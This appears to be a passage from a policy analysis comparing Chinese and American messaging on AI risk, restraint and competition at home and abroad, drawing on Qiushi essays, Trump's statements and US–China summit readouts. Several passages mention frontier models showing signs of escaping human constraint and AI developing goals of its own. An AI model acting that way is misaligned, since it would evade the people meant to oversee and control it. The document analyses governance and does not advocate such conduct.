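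An obvious weakness of this comparison is that the two texts differ in language, genre and subject. The first was a Chinese news report about three worried employees, and the second was an editorial about a chief executive's policy proposals, which foreigners read in English. Comparing the Chinese and English versions of the editorial, as Mokry did with official speeches, would keep the genre and subject the same. A softer Chinese version would suggest that the newspaper was playing up the quarrel for foreigners, and a harsher one would suggest that it was doing so for readers at home.

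### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest Chinese warning appeared two months later, in *Qiushi*'s issue of 16 November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan also warned that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发, *zhineng baofa*), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival.

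This warning takes up one sentence of a long essay about international politics. Qing Yuan, apparently a pen name, argues that AI improves too quickly for ordinary methods of assessment, and that its dangers cross borders, so no country can manage them alone. Qing Yuan also complains about inequality and, citing the World Bank, states that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models and attract 91% of the industry's venture capital.

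It then explains why governments have done so little. Negotiations on technical standards take years, and international bodies duplicate one another's work. Most important for relations with Washington, "individual countries" have repeatedly imposed export controls and formed exclusive clubs outside the UN. Qing Yuan argues that the resulting distrust has delayed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

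The proposed remedies are modest compared with the danger. Governments would develop better tools for detecting risks, help poorer countries with computing power and training, and keep AI under human control. They would begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be a realistic response to distrust, but these projects would do little about an AI system that had started to pursue its own goals.

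Qing Yuan worries that technology keeps outpacing governance and wants governance to speed up until it keeps pace, but does not call for technology to slow down. The essay also asks governments to give industry reasonable room to experiment within firm safety limits. Zhang compared AI to a wild horse in 2023. Qing Yuan instead calls it a "thousand-*li* horse", a Chinese term for an exceptional horse, and ends by urging readers to ride it well.

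### How much authority the essay has

*Qiushi* is the party's theory journal, two steps below a Central Committee document in authority. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The commentary on the regulator's website had already mentioned threats to human survival, but *Qiushi* ranks higher.

The essay still isn't an instruction, since it gives no ministry a task and sets no deadline. It quotes Xi's Shanghai speech as the guide to action and repeats his passage on human control almost word for word, but the sentence about human survival is Qing Yuan's own. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

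The leadership does not seem to have minded the sentence about human survival. Qiushiwang's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on the journal's website on 27 November, reprints the part of the essay that lists the dangers, including that sentence. It does not include the passage on export controls, which came later in the original. Editors in a censored system would be unlikely to have run the sentence again eleven days later if it had got them into trouble.

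The ambiguity of *zhineng baofa* matters less than one might think from the debate among English-speaking readers. *Baofa* can describe an eruption, an outbreak or a burst of growth in an industry. Chinese writers who mean the "intelligence explosion" of the AI safety literature more often use *baozha*. The essay elsewhere describes advanced agents as already showing signs of continuous self-evolution, which slightly favours "explosion" over "burst". But on either reading, a party member who had never heard of an intelligence explosion would still learn from the rest of the sentence that AI might end up threatening human survival.

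It is less clear that the essay counts as a domestic message of restraint. Its readers are party members, but nearly everything it recommends concerns other countries or international bodies. A cadre who studied it would learn what China wants from the world but would have no reason to do anything differently at work. Telling officials to show restraint is evidence of sincerity because a government that meant to race would risk confusing its own engineers. Publishing this essay carried little of that risk.

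### Concern or diplomacy

One explanation of the record is that officials and scientists in China became worried about AI and their concern spread outward. The Straits Times article gives roughly this account, placing the regulator's frameworks first and Xi's speech later. The dates partly support it.

| Date | Main audience | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Home | Ethics guidelines call for AI to stay "always under human control" |
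| July 2023 | Foreign | Zhang calls for a stop button |
| October 2023 | Foreign | The Initiative repeats the phrase about human control |
| September 2024 | Home | The first framework describes AI competing with humans for control |
| April 2025 | Home | Xi calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| May 2026 | Home | The agent guidelines leave final decisions to users |
| July 2026 | Both | Xi combines the 2025 measures with the phrase about human control |
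| November 2026 | Home | *Qiushi* mentions a threat to human survival |

The central phrase did appear at home first, and Xi's list of safeguards in Shanghai closely followed what he had told the Politburo 15 months earlier, so the policy already existed. But the detailed scenario in the 2024 framework came 14 months after Zhang's speech and carried out a promise that Beijing had already made abroad. Concerns seem to have passed in both directions between domestic and foreign messaging. This is mildly encouraging, because a promise to foreigners becomes at least a little harder to drop once it turns into guidance for Chinese companies.

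Irene Zhang, a contributor to ChinaTalk, sees other signs of real worry. In June 2026 Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at China's economic planning agency, summarised Xi's views at a press conference and heavily emphasised prevention. Zhang infers that Beijing expects regulators to act before risks spread. She also thinks most bargaining with AI companies will happen in private. If so, much of any restraint will not appear in published texts.

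The other explanation is that talk of AI safety helps Beijing get things it would want anyway. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, thought the Shanghai speech might be a show for foreigners. He compared it to Xi's 2017 Davos speech, where he presented China as a counterweight to Trump's tariffs. China then put economic pressure on South Korea, Japan and Australia over security disputes.

Beijing wants access to chips. Chen's fourth risk was foreign technology controls, Qing Yuan blamed export controls for the lack of cooperation, and the *Global Times* editorial presented China's exclusion as a safety problem. This complaint is the most consistent message in the record, and domestic and foreign audiences hear it in nearly the same words. Beijing surely means it, but is also asking for more computing power, which would let China develop AI faster.

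Beijing also wants influence in developing countries. In 2026 China set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Qing Yuan describes as a response to appeals from the Global South. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng applies Mao's phrase "encircling the cities from the countryside" to AI, which suggests winning over poorer countries first. Chinese offers of free models and training serve this purpose whether or not anyone in Beijing fears losing control of AI. International cooperation is also one of the six fields in the "AI+" initiative, so officials at home have instructions to pursue it.

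Both explanations can be true, since a government may fear rogue AI and also notice that the fear makes a good argument against export controls. The explanations differ mainly in what they predict about documents that foreigners have little reason to read. The May 2026 guidelines count somewhat in favour of real concern, because diplomacy doesn't need detailed rules about how a Chinese company should stop a misbehaving agent. Chen's list and the adoption targets in "AI+" count against the idea that this concern outweighs other goals.

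Legislation may provide more evidence. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law. A law that let a regulator stop a training run would bind Chinese companies regardless of US chip policy, and a government that cared only about diplomacy would have little reason to pass it. Additional paperwork requirements alone would not show whether China's restraint was sincere.

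## What Washington says about the AI race at home and in international forums

Washington changed what it told other countries about AI when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Biden's officials had spoken to foreign audiences mostly about shared danger, while Trump's officials talk about winning, both abroad and at home. The message to Americans changed less, because Biden's officials had mostly emphasized American leadership at home and had also promised that the country would stay ahead of China.

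### The Biden years

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States and China were among 28 countries that backed its declaration, which warned that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told delegates that countries could look for common solutions while competing, and announced a new US AI Safety Institute. A month later, at a defence forum in California, she said America was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and that there was "no way" it would let China catch up.

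These speeches are useful to compare because Raimondo gave both, and the dates are close. On competition, her Bletchley speech scores 1 and her California speech scores 2. She did not offer to slow AI development in either. Domestic policy did support her talk of risk, since two days before the summit Biden had signed the order requiring developers to report their safety tests.

On chips, Washington's domestic statements were a better guide to its policy than its international ones. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told an audience in Washington that in technologies such as advanced chips the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted the sale of such chips to China. Washington tightened those controls again in 2024, though a diplomat who had listened only to the speeches at Bletchley might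 have expected it to relax them.

The Biden administration's messaging on AI was much like Beijing's. Both governments warned domestic and foreign audiences about the dangers, spoke of leading mostly at home, and promised neither audience that they would slow down. Anyone who sees this pattern as a sign of bad faith in Beijing should have seen it the same way in Washington.

### The race at home

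The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It opens by comparing a race for "global dominance" in AI to the space race, and it lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies. These include approving data centres faster and removing rules that hold AI companies back. The plan ranks near the top of the American sources because it is a national strategy that gives officials instructions. It scores 2 for competition and is labelled "faster" for pace.

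The plan's score for loss of control is less obvious. The plan acknowledges that developers don't fully understand how their most advanced systems work, and it calls on the Pentagon's research agency to fund work on interpreting and controlling them. An analyst could give the plan a 2 for funding this research, but the research doesn't slow AI development.

The plan also criticises regulations proposed by international bodies as burdensome and their codes of conduct as vague. It directs the State and Commerce departments to argue abroad for rules that favour innovation and to counter Chinese influence. When American speeches abroad agree with the plan, it is largely because the speakers are following its instructions.

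Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent equates losing to China with permanent subservience, according to Sheehan's summary of his view. If that is right, his is the bleakest reason for racing, and it matters because he also handles the AI talks with Beijing. Someone with that view would probably accept only limits that did not affect the American lead, or limits on both countries that inspectors could check. The incident-reporting channel he offered China in September 2026 does not affect the lead.

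On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay calling for slower AI development, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump grouped fears about AI with climate change, his impeachments and the investigation of his ties to Russia.

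Trump named the danger in these posts in order to dismiss it, so a coding scheme that runs from "no mention" to "names the danger" would need another label, such as "denied". The distinction matters because a president who says nothing about loss of control may still worry about it in private, whereas one who has called it a hoax will find it more awkward to ask Congress for money to prevent it.

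Denying the danger was also politically risky. Most Americans told pollsters in 2026 that they preferred caution, and ABC News described AI as a growing political liability for Trump. He denied the danger anyway, which counts in favour of his sincerity. But he was also addressing people who liked the message. Basu reports that on the same day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview in Los Angeles. He assured thousands of technology executives, founders and investors over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

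His administration's actions did not always fit the posts. Trump boasted that it had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of its Mythos model. A government that rejected restraint in words had therefore held back one of the country's most advanced models, presumably setting back its own side in the race somewhat. But it did this only to one company, with which it was quarrelling, and other companies could carry on as before.

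Trump's tone softened over the next two months. On 29 September he said that he and a group of AI company leaders had signed an accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The *Washington Examiner* reported that on 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, which Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treated as a sign of openness to them.

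None of these steps restrains AI development. Companies that police themselves can review a model and still release it on schedule, and a task force can work on speeding AI up as easily as on slowing it down. The condition in the November remark is more informative about what Trump would give up for safety. He might accept guardrails that reduce the United States' lead, but apparently not ones that put it far behind.

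### The same message abroad

Vice President JD Vance introduced the new message to foreign audiences at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He said the United States was the leader in AI and planned to remain so. The United States refused to sign the summit's final statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI and had about 60 signatories, including China.

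At the UN that September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that Washington totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump had sounded more flexible in the General Assembly a day earlier. He said AI could be dangerous as well as very useful, and proposed an AI system to help verify that countries were obeying the ban on biological weapons. That proposal would have used AI to restrain another technology without limiting AI itself.

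A year later Trump made Kratsios's argument in almost the same words, telling the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a global scheme to control" AI. Griffing (2026) quotes him this way in *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech*, while Roytburg and others have "globalist scheme". Trump also said that people who used to warn about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all", and that he would not stifle growth. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just called for binding safety measures, which neither the United States nor China supported.

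On 19 November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, a meeting of 21 Pacific economies, that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements". He said leaders had to manage those elements carefully, but promised not to let anyone control or stifle AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

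Each of Trump's two speeches in the autumn of 2026 came soon after he had spoken about AI at home, so each can be compared with the domestic remarks that preceded it.

| 2026 | Audience | Loss of control | Competition | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September, posts | Home | Denied | 2 | Faster |
| 22 September, UN | Foreign | Denied | 1 | Faster |
| Early November, remark on guardrails | Home | Risks are manageable | 2 | Silent |
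| 19 November, APEC | Foreign | "Bad elements" need managing | 1 | Faster |

"Faster" here includes refusing to slow down. The foreign texts score only 1 for competition because Trump boasted abroad that the United States was ahead but did not name China as the country to beat. He opened the UN speech by saying that American technology was "second to none", according to Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*. At APEC he was proud that the United States was the "world leader" in AI.

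Washington talks about competition a little more politely abroad than at home, as Beijing does. Otherwise, it tells both audiences much the same thing. It promises neither audience that it will hold back, which puts it in the bottom row of the four patterns, consistent but without a match.

A government in that row may be stating its plan, or it may think restraint would look weak. The record since Paris favours the first explanation. Three senior officials made the same argument in four forums over 21 months, and the government instructed its diplomats to make it in its AI strategy. The timing of the UN speech lends some support to the second. Trump received Xi at the White House two days later, and a president who expects to bargain has a reason not to offer concessions in public beforehand.

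The messages in each pair are also less independent than they look. Fox News broadcast the UN speech to Americans six weeks before the midterm elections, and much of it concerned subjects that Trump's supporters care about, such as immigration and transgender children. Trump also used it to instruct American officials that all US government documents would from then on say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Strict analysts would label the speech's audience "both" and drop the speech from the comparison. If Trump is mostly talking to Americans even in international forums, his home and foreign messages will agree whatever he intends.

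### One disputed word

News organisations differed on the kind of AI regulation Trump rejected at APEC. Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's report, quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) also used "robust" and credited it to White House pool reports, which a few journalists write on behalf of the rest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* has "globalist regulation" instead. Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) also uses "globalist", as does Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*.

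"Globalist" seems more likely, because it is one of Trump's favourite words and the two reports that have "robust" may both come from one pool reporter who misheard. A recording would settle the question.

The choice affects whether the speech is consistent with what Trump said at home. Opposing "robust" regulation means opposing strong rules anywhere, which is hard to reconcile with not minding guardrails ten days earlier. If the word was "globalist", the speaker could still accept strong American rules, so the two November statements would be compatible, and an observer who relied on Bloomberg's version might report a gap that did not exist. Either way, the speaker also rejects "anything to control and stifle" AI in the same sentence, which leaves little room for a slower pace.

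In his General Assembly speech, Trump blurred the difference between opposing international rules and opposing restraint. He objected to the UN's AI plans in the same passage in which he attacked a global carbon tax and the International Criminal Court, complaining in all three cases that foreigners had no right to govern Americans. A government could sincerely hold that view and still limit its own companies. Trump's administration has shown little wish to do so across the industry, but the speech alone doesn't prove that.

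Washington also supports some controls on AI. Days before the APEC speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence for some exports of advanced chips. The aim was to keep China from using computing power in those countries. The rule may well slow China's AI development, but it is not an act of restraint, which would require the United States to accept a disadvantage itself.

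### Whose words count

Americans calling for restraint are easy to find. On 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Security Council for shared international rules on AI. Roytburg reports that Altman told the Council OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. But Huang called fears about AI overblown, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, blamed what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

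Congress also disagrees with the president, though not always in the same direction. In July 2025, three weeks before the Action Plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) contrasts his September remark with calls from both parties for regulation. Business Standard reports that members of Congress hostile to China are pressing for tighter export controls.

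The president and the texts he signs still outrank all of these people as a guide to the government's message.

Voices other than the president's matter more for predicting what the country will do. Congress can pass laws that bind the president, and a treaty limiting AI would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. If the president promises restraint and the Senate opposes it, the promise may last only until the next president takes office, and a refusal may be just as temporary. Members of both parties are asking for AI regulation, so Beijing would be unwise to conclude from Trump's speeches that the United States will never adopt it.

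The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in 1998 that public disagreement can make a democracy's threats easier to believe. An opposition party gains by criticising a bluff, so if it supports the government's threat, the government probably means it. The argument also applies fairly well to promises of restraint. A promise to limit AI training would be more believable if both parties backed it, particularly members who usually demand that America stay ahead. Opponents who wanted stricter safety rules would also have a strong reason to tell the public if the president secretly broke the promise. China has no opposition party that could back or expose its government's promises in this way.

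AI companies set much of the pace of AI development themselves. Altman can delay an OpenAI model without asking anyone, so his words about OpenAI's plans are more informative than a senator's. He also said much the same thing at home and abroad. About ten days before he spoke at the UN, he wrote in a social media post that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He added that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. His statements come closer to a consistent message of restraint at home and abroad than anything the Trump administration has said.

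Amodei's essay may have hurt his own interests. Stocks slipped the Monday after it appeared, as investors considered the prospect of slower construction. Trump threatened AI companies with his administration's criminal and regulatory powers in a post that singled out Amodei. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. He meant this as a reason to distrust them, but under the theory of costly signals such a call would be a reason to believe them, because a company that did not fear its own technology would have no motive to ask for rules that might ruin it.

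It is less certain that the rules would ruin anyone. Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily afford the testing and verification that Altman and Amodei want. If smaller competitors could not afford it, the two men's companies would lose less from regulation than Trump supposed and might even gain. Their requests would then be much weaker evidence that they sincerely want restraint. A voluntary delay would be harder to explain as self-interest, because no rule would hold back their competitors.

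Observers in Beijing have to choose which Americans to listen to, and their choice can change what they conclude about the United States. Altman's statements suggest the country is ready to slow down, while Sacks's suggest it thinks the whole issue is a plot. It would help to record which speakers could carry out what they promised.

### A gap or a change of mind

Between mid-September and mid-November 2026, Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, signed an accord on reviewing AI, said he didn't mind guardrails, and then told foreign leaders he would not let anyone stifle AI. He may have changed his mind or said different things to different audiences.

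If Trump tailored his message to his audience, his statements at home should resemble each other and differ from those abroad. If he changed his mind, his early statements should resemble each other, wherever he made them, and differ from the later ones.

The record doesn't fit the first pattern, because his statements at home differed more from one another than from his statements abroad. The statements abroad barely changed. He told both the UN and APEC that people had to be careful with AI and that he opposed attempts to control it. At home he sounded more dismissive than that in September and more open in November.

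A simple change of mind doesn't explain Trump's statements either, because his first friendly remark about guardrails came before the "hoax" posts. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, he warned against slowing AI down but did not oppose some guardrails. The next day he said the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president. On 24 September, Roytburg reports, he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

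Trump seems to have had no fixed meaning for "guardrail." He could think that robots will never take over and still want safeguards against fraud or hacking, so the "hoax" posts and the November remark don't strictly contradict each other. What he said about pace hardly varied, and he didn't offer in any of these statements to slow development, to Americans or to anyone else. His position on development may not have changed at all, while his tone changed with the news and perhaps with the last person he had spoken to.

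Some of the change may still be real. Huang had done much to shape the White House's approach to AI and China, and by November he had left Nvidia. Losing an influential adviser may have changed Trump's views, with no intent to deceive foreigners. Before the election on 3 November, Trump also had a reason to calm voters who were worried about AI, and the accord and the task force both date from those weeks. That reason was weaker when he made the November remark, so it is slightly more likely that he meant it.

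When a president's message shifts this quickly, it is safer to compare all his statements at home over several months with all his statements abroad than to pair the texts closest in date. The "hoax" posts came eight days before the UN speech and the accord seven days after it. An analyst who paired the speech with the posts would find two messages against restraint. One who paired it with the accord, the nearest text, would find a president more willing to accept checks on AI at home than abroad, and might conclude that he was hiding his flexibility to bargain with Xi.

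Instructions to officials would help show whether Trump's policy has changed or only his tone. If he had come to favour real limits, he would eventually have to tell agencies to enforce them, and companies would notice. Giving the task force a budget and the authority to delay a model's release could amount to such an instruction. An accord that leaves companies to police themselves requires much less of the government, and a president could drop it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

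## What each government reported from the US–China summits

After two governments meet, each usually publishes its own account of the meeting, called a readout. Each readout is for both citizens and foreigners, so an analyst can't use it to compare what a government says at home with what it says abroad. But readouts show what each government is willing to let its citizens read about its dealings with the other. Each government also has reason not to invent details, because the other was in the room and can dispute them. A commitment that appears in both readouts is therefore more credible than one that appears in only one.

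Omissions are harder to interpret. A government may leave out a point because it never agreed to it, would rather its public didn't notice it, or wanted a short text.

### Five meetings

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed AI safety and raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China | Officials discussed AI governance and objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
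| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Bessent mentioned AI talks informally | The leaders agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a channel for incidents, and agreement on the term "super intelligence" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for incidents |
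| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump: "joint guardrails". Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

The Geneva talks were the first official dialogue on AI between the United States and China. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes their results as modest. Each government reported its own complaint but not the other's.

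The two governments' accounts agreed most clearly after the Lima meeting. *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide* quotes the White House as saying that the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...", and China's readout contained the same commitment in nearly the same words. The commitment probably required little of either government. Jake Sullivan told reporters that nobody had feared either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The commitment is therefore a poor example of restraint, even though both sides published it.

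Little further cooperation followed for a year and a half, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* points out. Trump then visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

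Washington said less about the AI talks. Two days earlier, the White House had published *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet that promoted the summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced the talks, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed them.

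### 24 September 2026

Officials had begun talking about AI before Xi reached Washington in September. Bessent had met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York for trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges there as candid and constructive. Roytburg reports that Bessent said he had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the proposal also covered greater transparency.

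At the Security Council on 23 September, Amodei asked governments to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and finally build a global alert system. Trump's Treasury secretary was already offering China a two-country version of the alert system in the same month that Trump attacked Amodei's warnings.

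On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." He ended with the line about the Justice Department being America's guardrail. Hours later the two presidents spoke at the White House. Trump said only that they would discuss AI along with security and technology. Xi said that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

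Trump and Xi then talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office, and Beijing published its account first. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's readout, in which Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. According to the readout, Trump replied that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had published nothing on the meeting by the next morning.

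Ten days earlier, Trump had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. He may have been more serious about AI in private than in public, or Chinese officials may have made his remarks sound more serious than they were. Nobody outside the meeting could tell which from the Chinese text alone.

The White House announced both the dialogue and the incident channel late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Hours earlier, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also announced the dialogue and the channel, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which listed AI seventh.

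Trump's claim about China's position was partly right. Beijing has not promised anyone it will slow AI development, so if Trump meant that neither country wanted new limits on development, he described China's position fairly well. But nothing Xi said about AI in the Chinese readout amounts to leaving it alone.

### More cooperative in the talks than in public

People who distrust governments on AI usually suspect them of sounding cooperative abroad while racing at home. In September, the Trump administration was more cooperative in its talks with China than in Trump's public statements, as Roytburg observed at the time.

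The gap has several possible explanations. Trump had just told Americans that the danger was a hoax, so promoting a safety agreement would have made him look inconsistent. He may also have been bargaining. Or Bessent and Trump may not have coordinated, which would make the gap an example of what Casler and Jost call transmission noise.

None of these reasons matters much, because the two positions barely conflict.

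The channel doesn't stop either country from training any model. A president can reject every limit on American companies and still want a warning if a Chinese model starts attacking power stations. A government that meant to race would want the channel about as much as one that meant to hold back, since both would like to avoid a war started by a misunderstanding.

The talks weren't very private either. Bessent described his proposal to reporters before the summit, and the White House published the result the day after Trump's post. Someone who read only the post would have underestimated Washington's willingness to talk, but there was no offer to slow down for them to miss.

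Xi also had a reason to sound cooperative. According to Roytburg, Xi's main requests that week included looser American chip controls, and his remark that the two countries should "not guard against each other" could easily refer to those controls. Xi's phrase about human control had been in Chinese ethics guidelines since 2021, so he is unlikely to have borrowed it from the speakers who, as Roytburg notes, had told the Security Council something very similar the day before.

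### The Chinese and English versions

China's readout of the Oval Office meeting differs slightly between its Chinese and English versions. The Chinese wording here comes from a report by the Russian news agency Sputnik, and the official English wording comes from Stan's article.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 中美都是人工智能大国 | China and the US are both major AI powers | Both "have strong AI capabilities" |
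| 双方有竞争 | The two sides compete | "They may have competition" |
| 各展所长 | Each makes the most of its own strengths | "draw on each other's strengths" |

In Mokry's terms, the first two are differences of degree. The third is arguably a difference of substance, because the Chinese text describes each country developing its own strengths, while the English suggests that the two countries share them. All three make China sound a little more accommodating in English, the same tendency Mokry found in older documents.

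Three phrases from one paragraph are not much evidence, and some of the differences may just be clumsy translation. In May, Xinhua's English report of Guo's announcement called the two countries "leading AI powers", so Beijing doesn't consistently hide that description from foreigners. The two versions agree on restraint. Both call for humans to keep control of AI, and neither mentions pace.

The Chinese and English versions of the list of eight outcomes differ even less. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), refers to a "next dialogue" in November and a "communication channel" for AI incidents, while the English has "next exchange" and "bilateral communication channel". The White House used the same English wording, which suggests that officials from both countries worked on it together.

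If they did, the remaining differences between the American and Chinese texts are more likely to be deliberate. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that China promised the next exchange "in November" and the White House promised it "by November 2026", which is a small difference. The other difference is the name of the technology.

### "Super intelligence"

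According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's list of outcomes used "AI" throughout and did not mention any such agreement.

When reporters asked about this on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term and that the parties could discuss the matter further "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This implies that the two governments had not yet agreed on a term. The Chinese version, which the Hong Kong China News Agency carried, has the same meaning, so Beijing was no blunter with Chinese readers than with foreign ones.

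Perhaps Xi politely told Trump that Americans could call the dialogue whatever they liked, and the White House reported this as agreement. Both governments' statements would then be roughly accurate.

The Shenzhen readout fits this explanation. In September, Chinese officials reported that Trump talked about "AI", although he had been writing "super intelligence" that same morning. In November, they attributed his own term to him. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a republished Xinhua report, describes Trump urging cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", while Xi talks about "artificial intelligence".

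The disagreement is trivial in itself, but it shows that the White House can announce that Xi agreed to something when Beijing will not confirm it, so other American claims about what Xi accepted deserve some caution.

The new term also makes American texts harder to compare with Chinese ones. Trump uses it for AI in general, not only for the superhuman systems researchers mean by it. An analyst who searched American documents for the term after September 2026 might count a remark about chip sales as a warning about superhuman machines. The two governments could also disagree about what the incident channel covers. Bessent has described it as a channel for incidents involving "SI" models, which could mean only the most advanced systems, while China has described it as one for "AI incidents".

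### Shenzhen

Three days before Trump and Xi met again, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. That day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries would affect the summit. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to a report on Sina. Qing Yuan made the same complaint in an essay in that day's *Qiushi*.

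The meeting on 19 November was friendly and lasted an hour. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Leaders in Yarhi-Milo's study trusted personal impressions of this sort more than costly signals. The two men also discussed trade, farm products and Taiwan, so they can't have spent long on AI.

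There were three accounts afterwards of what Trump and Xi had said about AI. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in December. This was more than he had offered other leaders at APEC, where he promised not to let anyone control or stifle AI. Bessent described an agreement on military decisions. In the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control.

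Bessent described the agreement to CNBC the day after the meeting. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These commitments differ, because a drone that chose one target by itself would break the first but perhaps not the others. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who approved a list of targets a week earlier was involved in some sense.

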